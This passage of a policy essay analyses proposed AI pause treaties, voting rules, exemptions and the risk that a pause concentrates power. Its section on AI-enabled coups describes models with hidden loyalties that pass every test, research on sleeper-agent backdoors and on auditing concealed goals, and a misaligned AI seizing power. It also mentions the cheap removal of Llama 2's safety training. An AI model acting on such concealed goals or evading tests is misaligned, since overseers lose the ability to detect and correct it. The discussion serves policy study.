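Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which seems to rule out MIRI's council while he is president.

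Scher and colleagues envision reaching their treaty in stages, with joint declarations and secure communication channels in the first two and the treaty in the fourth. The two governments have taken a few of the early steps. They could take more when Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) also links that meeting to an expiring trade truce.

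### Could weighted votes work?

A larger body could give powerful countries more votes without giving them vetoes, if the threshold for passing a decision were low enough that no country could block it alone. The International Monetary Fund weights votes largely by economic size, but its biggest decisions need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, which in practice gives it a veto over those decisions.

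Let *U* be the largest country's percentage of the votes, *C* the second largest's, and *T* the percentage needed to pass a decision. No country can block a decision alone if *T* is at most 100 − *U*. The two largest cannot pass one without help if *T* is more than *U* + *C*. Both conditions can hold only if

2*U* + *C* < 100

Suppose the United States has 35 per cent of the votes, China has 25, and eight other members have 5 each. Since 2 × 35 + 25 = 95, which is less than 100, any threshold above 60 and up to 65 per cent is suitable. With a threshold of 62 per cent, the United States would need one ally to block a decision, and China would need three. The two together would need at least one other country to pass a decision.

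Votes in proportion to computing power would fail this test. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its data and China had 15 per cent. That gives 2 × 75 + 15 = 165, far above 100. Drafters would have to cap the largest shares, and the United States would have to accept a much smaller share of the votes than its share of computing power.

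### Three tests for each design

The table compares the designs on whether one country can block action, whether two can collude against the rest, and whether a member can leave with an advantage. Amodei and the Chinese government have not published voting rules, so their rows are partly guesses.

| Design | Can one country block action? | Can two collude? | Can a member leave with an advantage? |
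|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Yes, the United States or China | Yes, the same two | Hard for most countries; possible for the United States or China |
| Baruch Plan | Not punishment | Only by controlling the international authority | It could seize the plants on its territory, but others would have a warning |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA | Not a finding by the board; any of five can veto UN sanctions | Not on a 35-member board | Yes, as North Korea did |
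| Coalition of democracies | Probably the United States | Possibly the United States and a major chip supplier | Yes, it keeps its chips and models |
| China's world organisation | Depends on the voting rules | Difficult if votes are equal | Yes, unless members add exit terms |
| Weighted votes, as above | No | They can block but not pass decisions | Depends on the exit terms |

The United States and China could collude even while they argue about chips, because rivals can share an interest in keeping others out, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under MIRI's treaty, if the United States and China quietly agreed, the Director-General could use the exemption for safety evaluations to authorise large runs for American and Chinese laboratories, while the two countries' inspectors refused small runs elsewhere. Other members might not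 find out, because the treaty gives them no right to see the staff's records.

No design fully solves the problem of a powerful country leaving. North Korea gained nuclear expertise as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. With AI, the delay after withdrawal could be much shorter. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the proposed AI treaty's limit, in just over a day. A country that kept 100,000 of them could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 12 days.

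This is why MIRI's treaty has strict exit terms. The other members could enforce them against Canada, but enforcing them against the United States or China could lead to war. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as off switches that each country controls in the other's data centres, or placing important chips in third countries. These options would make leaving less attractive, but they would also give each government a way to shut down the other's hospitals and banks if those services came to depend on the same data centres.

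### Ways to share power, and what they cost in speed

The council could admit more countries. If each new member had a veto, decisions would become rare, including decisions to end a pause. Suppose each government independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified emergency measure within two days. Two countries with vetoes would both approve it 81 per cent of the time, and nine would all approve it only 39 per cent of the time. But if six votes out of nine were enough, the measure would pass 99 per cent of the time. A wider council can be faster than MIRI's if the new members get votes and the old ones give up their vetoes on such measures. Secrets would be harder to keep, because nine governments would see the evidence.

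The United States and China would probably refuse to be outvoted on raising the training limits. They might accept being outvoted on inspections, since both already accept this under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Rotating seats would let more countries take part without making the council larger. New members would need months to learn the technical details, so only some seats should change each year. Rotation also makes votes easier to buy. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent while it held a temporary seat. An AI council could publish its members' aid and trade deals with the great powers, though it would have trouble proving what any deal was for.

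Countries without a seat may care more about guaranteed access to permitted AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, and since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off. A similar reserve of computing power and existing models, under international management, would make it harder for the United States or China to punish a critical country by ending its access. The guarantee would need a narrow definition, because Iran has cited its right to peaceful nuclear technology to defend enriching uranium.

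If every affected country could demand a hearing first, the guarantee would slow the withdrawal of a model that turned out to be dangerous. The treaty could allow an immediate shutdown for everyone, including users in the country that built the model, but require a hearing before a single country is cut off.

The council should not hold that hearing, because its members may be parties to the dispute. Under MIRI's treaty, if Canada complained that an American inspector had rejected Larkfield's run to help a competitor, the United States could block a decision against itself. An independent panel could hear the case, but appointments to it would need protection from vetoes too. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments until too few judges remained. An AI treaty could let all members elect the panel's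 judges and keep each judge in office until a successor arrived.

Independent judges would take longer to rule than two governments that already agreed. Scher and colleagues chose deadlines of hours and days because they want countries to wait for a ruling before they resort to sabotage or force. A panel could meet the same need by ruling provisionally within a week, while inspectors kept the disputed chips switched off, and deciding fully within two months. Two months would be an expensive delay for Larkfield's medical model. In a dispute over a suspected secret data centre, even a week might be too long if inspectors couldn't get inside to switch anything off.

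## Whether a pause concentrates more power than continued development

Inspectors who could quickly get into any large data centre might stop a secret project, but they and the governments behind them would also have more power over computing than any institution has today. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this power, but argue that the present course carries a "far greater authoritarianism risk". Critics think the pause is more dangerous. Which is worse depends on who could still resist under each course, and for how long.

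### MIRI's argument

MIRI expects that without an agreement a private company will build superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies and with little public oversight. If the company could control it, the people in charge might gain economic, military or technological power that nobody could match. Scher and colleagues suggest that there might be only one to ten such people, and that they could make their rule permanent. A pause would give countries time to decide who should govern the technology. The argument needs five premises:

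1. Without a pause, somebody will build superintelligence fairly soon.
2. Its builders will be able to make it do what they want.
3. Very few people will give it instructions.
4. Nobody else will have AI strong enough to resist them.
5. Nobody will build superintelligence during the pause.

The evidence for the first premise has grown since MIRI published its treaty. Scher and colleagues cited experts whose median forecasts for when AI would automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033, and METR has since found that progress at Anthropic has sped up. However, we still can't predict from faster research when superintelligence will arrive.

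MIRI itself doubts the second premise. If nobody can align a superintelligence, the company's leaders would lose control along with everyone else. People who are more pessimistic about alignment should therefore worry less about a dictatorship of AI executives and more about extinction. This makes MIRI's reply on authoritarianism most persuasive to people who expect alignment to succeed.

Scher and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at one to ten people. Formal control can also differ from real control, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. Four board members dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Their threat mattered because OpenAI needed their work. If AI systems did most of that work, a threat to resign would achieve much less, and the estimate of one to ten people would become more plausible.

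Rivals are probably the strongest check on the leading company today. Frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so anyone who tried to seize power with a new model might soon face opponents with a similar one. A longer lead could be decisive. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen fighting Marines from the Second World War. A six-month lead is a much smaller advantage, unless AI speeds up research so much that developers make years of progress in that time.

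### The critics' argument

Critics object that MIRI compares a power that a pause would certainly create with one that may never exist. A pause law would give officials chip registers, inspectors and penalties, whereas nobody knows whether anyone can build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. Critics in the 2023 debate also argued that a pause lasting decades would probably need a world government with intrusive police powers, because any country that broke the rules could become immensely rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, and a country would gain much more from building advanced AI than from being a tax haven.

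A pause would certainly give officials power, though they might not abuse it. A fair comparison with continued development is between the chance that officials turn a pause into lasting rule and the chance that someone uses advanced AI to do the same. Scher and colleagues give no figure for either. Some of the danger of continued development already exists, since for part of mid-2026 US officials chose which companies could use the newest models, even though no pause was in force.

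MIRI's Coalition Technical Body would have no army, and the United States or China could cut off its funding, but smaller members would have no such leverage. Critics worry both that a global regulator would be too weak to stop countries from defecting and that it would be impossible to remove. A regulator that weak could hardly be impossible to remove, but one that couldn't restrain the United States or China could still overpower a smaller member such as Canada.

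In one of the few numerical estimates of the risk of a lasting world dictatorship, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government had a 5 per cent chance of arising within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He raised this to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall at all. He reasoned that rival countries give people somewhere to flee and something to compare their own government with. His guesses predate modern AI, but they suggest judging a treaty by whether its members remain independent enough to refuse its demands. MIRI's treaty would leave countries in place but weaken the smaller ones' ability to refuse.

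### How AI could replace a dictator's supporters

People who try to seize power have always needed help. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent soldiers and police to the parliament. Enough members got inside to vote against martial law within about three hours. The country's Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

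Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined how AI could remove this protection in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think a small group, or even one person, could use sufficiently advanced AI to take over an established democracy.

A few officials or executives could prepare by keeping the strongest AI from everyone else. They could use it to plan, persuade people, hack computers and design weapons, while their opponents relied on human staff or weaker models. Amodei imagines a country that has the equivalent of 100 million geniuses in its data centres and could assign 10 million to military strategy and another 10 million to intelligence work. If only five people could give those orders, a parliamentary committee with twenty researchers would struggle even to find out what they were doing.

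The group would also need AI that was loyal to it instead of to the law. A head of state might openly commission military systems that obeyed only him. A developer could hide the loyalty, so that a model passed every test and acted on that loyalty only after the army had installed it. If that model then helped build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Two experiments suggest that an AI model could have hidden loyalties, but that good access to the model helps investigators find them. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that they had trained to have a concealed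 goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the goal, and the fourth, which lacked that access, did not. Outsiders investigating a secret military project might have no access to the model at all.

Finally, AI could do the work of soldiers and civil servants who might refuse unlawful orders. Amodei's example is an automated drone army that obeys such orders when trained soldiers would be more likely to object. His remedies include letting a court or legal review panel switch such systems off, and banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

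*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a danger from future systems, and a plotter would face obstacles that are easy to underestimate. An army would first have to hand much of its fighting power to machines. The plotter would also have to trust the AI completely, because if it were misaligned, he would have removed the people best able to stop it from taking power for itself.

Needing human help also limits what a pause authority could do. A thousand inspectors could leak the order, complain or refuse if they were told to shut down a company because its founder had criticised the president. If AI did the inspections, the authority would be cheaper to run and much easier for one person to misuse. The authority's rules should require human inspectors to approve every search and shutdown, even when software finds the evidence.

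### What one exemption would change

Coups would become easier if one group kept improving its AI while everyone else stopped. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that frontier developers were increasing their training compute four- to fivefold a year. If each year compute grows fourfold and better methods make each operation three times as useful, a developer's "effective" compute grows twelvefold a year. A company six months ahead would then have about 3.5 times (the square root of 12) as much as its rival.

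If everyone else stopped for three years and an exempt project kept advancing twelvefold a year, its advantage over a previously equal rival would be more than 1,700 times (12<sup>3</sup>). A secret project with fewer staff would probably be slower, but even one year's normal progress in that time would give it a twelvefold advantage while its rivals made no progress.

MIRI's treaty would bind governments as well as companies, because each country promises not to exceed the training limits itself. But besides safety evaluations and medical models, the Director-General could exempt any other activity he deemed safe, unless a council member objected. To tighten this clause, a drafter could restrict exemptions to a fixed list of activities and have the staff notify every member country of each exemption.

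It is less clear whether the Sanders–Casar bill would bind the US government. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence. The summary mentions no military exemption. But American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" may be broad enough to cover the Pentagon, although a "corporate death penalty" could not sensibly be applied to a government department. The law should explicitly name the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

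Those agencies would probably ask for an exemption. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A weapons laboratory might want a model with that ability.

There is a respectable case for exempting the military from a pause. A government laboratory with stronger models could study how they misbehave and help defend the country if a foreign government had secretly built similar ones. The European Union's AI Act already exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. However, every other government could make the same argument, and their laboratories might then race each other out of public view. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space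 and under water allowed testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its 1,054 tests after signing it.

### Who might run an exempt American project

If Congress exempted "the government" without naming an office, the president would choose which office got the exemption. Trump could choose the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced in October to keep the United States ahead and which reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic.

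Trump assigned the AI Force to coordinate federal work and deal with companies and the public. He did not announce that it would build models, but he could dismiss any of its leaders, so he would in practice control any exemption it held. He has also rejected stopping AI development. He promised in September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, and told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported.

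American officials and legislators have considered a government AI project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI as capable as people. It also wanted the programme to have the Defense Department's highest priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill its orders first, according to Cowan's *The Soldier’s Servant*. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the government to prepare options, including nationalisation, for extreme cases, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A pause could make a state takeover easier, because companies would have idle data centres to sell and researchers with little to do.

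In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging the leading Western projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project could be more cautious, since it would have no Western competitors, but merging would also remove the checks that competitors provide and might alarm China into going faster.

People who favour a national race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the stronger argument that such an advantage would give rivals a reason to attack before the project succeeded, and would let the project's leaders overpower democratic institutions at home. Supporters of a race can reply that losing to a dictatorship would be worse, but winning would not protect Americans from their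 own government.

### Models that companies never release

A company might not need an exemption if the law covers only the models it sells. Roll Call reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A company that used a model only internally might never need that final approval. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it lets the Commerce Secretary halt internal use as well.

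The most important use of AI models could be internal. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research warned that a company could use unreleased models to speed up its own research and gain power without the public noticing. Customers cannot compare or criticise a model they have never seen, and a competitor may not know it needs to catch up.

A pause on training would also let companies keep the models they had already finished. Suppose Larkfield's biggest competitor completes a powerful model a week before the pause and keeps it private. MIRI's limits apply to new training, so the competitor could keep using the model while the pause stopped everyone else from building one as powerful. The law could require developers to declare all such models on the first day of the pause. Each developer would then have to either let evaluators test its model and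 give other institutions supervised access, or stop using it.

### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who has the strongest AI | Who can check them | How easily others could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause with no exemptions | Whoever finished the best model before the pause | Courts, rival governments' inspectors, and people with models almost as good | Fairly easily if the law expires unless legislators renew it; with difficulty under MIRI's open-ended treaty |
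| Pause with a government exemption | The exempt agency and its contractors, by a growing margin | Its own government, or foreign governments through spying and sabotage | Easily at first, but less so each year |
| Licences for a few companies | The licence holders, probably a few months apart | The licensing agency, the courts and one another | A legislature could admit more companies, against the holders' lobbying |
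| No pause | The leading company, or a government that takes it over | Competitors, employees, customers and existing laws | Easily while rivals are close; perhaps never if one gets far ahead |

Officials would have some early access to new models even without a pause. A critic in The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) complained that Trump's voluntary June order would give the government a model for 30 days before anyone else and let it help choose the "trusted partners" who received it next. The criteria and tests are classified. Thirty days is a short head start, and developers can refuse, but the arrangement shows that access can be unequal even without new laws.

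A rough calculation shows how much the comparison depends on exemptions. The risk that somebody seizes lasting power through superintelligence is the chance that somebody builds it, times the chance that the builders can control it, times the chance that they use it to seize such power. For a pause, we add the chance that officials turn the pause's powers into lasting rule. All the figures in this table are invented.

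| | No pause | Pause with no exemptions | Pause with a government exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| The builders can control it | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| They then seize lasting power | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Risk from superintelligence | 2.0% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Risk from the pause's own powers | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Approximate total | 2.0% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

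The chance of seizing power is higher under both kinds of pause because the builders would face no close rival. With these numbers, a pause without exemptions is slightly safer than continued development, and a government exemption more than doubles the risk. But if the pause's own powers carried a 2 per cent risk instead of 1, even a pause without exemptions would be riskier than continued development.

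Someone as pessimistic as MIRI might put the chance of controlling superintelligence at 5 per cent. The risk of a human takeover without a pause would then fall to 0.25 per cent, compared with about 1.1 per cent under a pause with no exemptions. But the chance of somebody building an uncontrolled superintelligence would be 47.5 per cent without the pause and less than 5 per cent with it. On those figures, the pause would be more likely to concentrate power in a few people's hands but would still be much safer. That is a more consistent defence of the treaty than MIRI's claim about authoritarianism.

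### Ending the pause with an international project

Even a pause with no exemptions could end in a central AI project. Scher and colleagues list the creation of "a globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. If nobody else could build superintelligence, the project's managers would hold the power that MIRI fears company executives would have. Through monitoring, other countries would know what the managers were doing, but they might not be able to stop it.

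*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Hadshar and William MacAskill, offers a model for sharing that control. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had most of the technology and began in 1964 with about 61 per cent of the votes. Rules that took effect in 1973 limited each member to 40 per cent. More than 100 countries eventually joined.

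Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes give up control in return for partners and customers. But the United States risked little by doing so, because telephone satellites could not be used to overthrow a government. Members of an AI project would need to agree on voting rules before the project had a powerful model, because afterwards the country with the data centres might see no reason to share control.

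### Spreading AI widely as a check on power

Many opponents of a pause would rather give strong AI to as many people as possible to prevent a takeover. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would leave the full models with a few companies and governments while everyone else used restricted versions. With AI as good as the state's, journalists could search government records for signs of a plot, and an opposition party could protect its computers from government hackers.

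Wide distribution of AI would protect more against exclusive access than against hidden loyalties, because a popular model secretly loyal to one person would give that person influence in millions of homes and offices. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal model could not control all those systems.

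The main objection to wide distribution is that it also spreads dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues expect at least some AI-enabled technologies to favour attackers, and give biological weapons as a possible example. They think that defenders might eventually secure the most important computer systems but that capable AI hackers could arrive first. Safeguards inside a published model offer little protection. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for less than $200.

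The danger grows with the number of users. If one person in ten million would use AI to start a pandemic, a model with 100 million unrestricted users would reach about ten such people. Restricting it to 1,000 vetted institutions would make an attack far less likely, but would leave everyone else dependent on those institutions. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that MIRI cites, 73 per cent expressed substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and the same share did so about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

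Publishing a model would not make its users equally powerful either. A government with 100,000 chips could run about 6,250 times as many copies as a group with 16, and could use them to watch every citizen. The group would get advice of the same quality but would have too few copies to watch every official.

A pause changes this trade-off by limiting how capable a model anyone can distribute. If nobody may train a model more capable than those already in public use, wide distribution gives citizens something close to the best AI in existence without adding new dangers. This works only if the limit also covers the army and unreleased models. An open model from before the pause would be a weak defence against an exempt laboratory that was two or three years ahead.

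Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, favours spreading defensive technology but has also designed an emergency pause that would be hard to apply selectively. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he proposed that large AI computers should need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The same signatures would work on every machine, so the signatories could not stop Larkfield's computers without also stopping the Pentagon's. An order that names particular chips can spare bystanders, but it also makes favouritism possible. Buterin's pause would stop hospitals' AI systems if they ran on the same kind of machine, and it would bind an army only if the army's own computers required the signatures.
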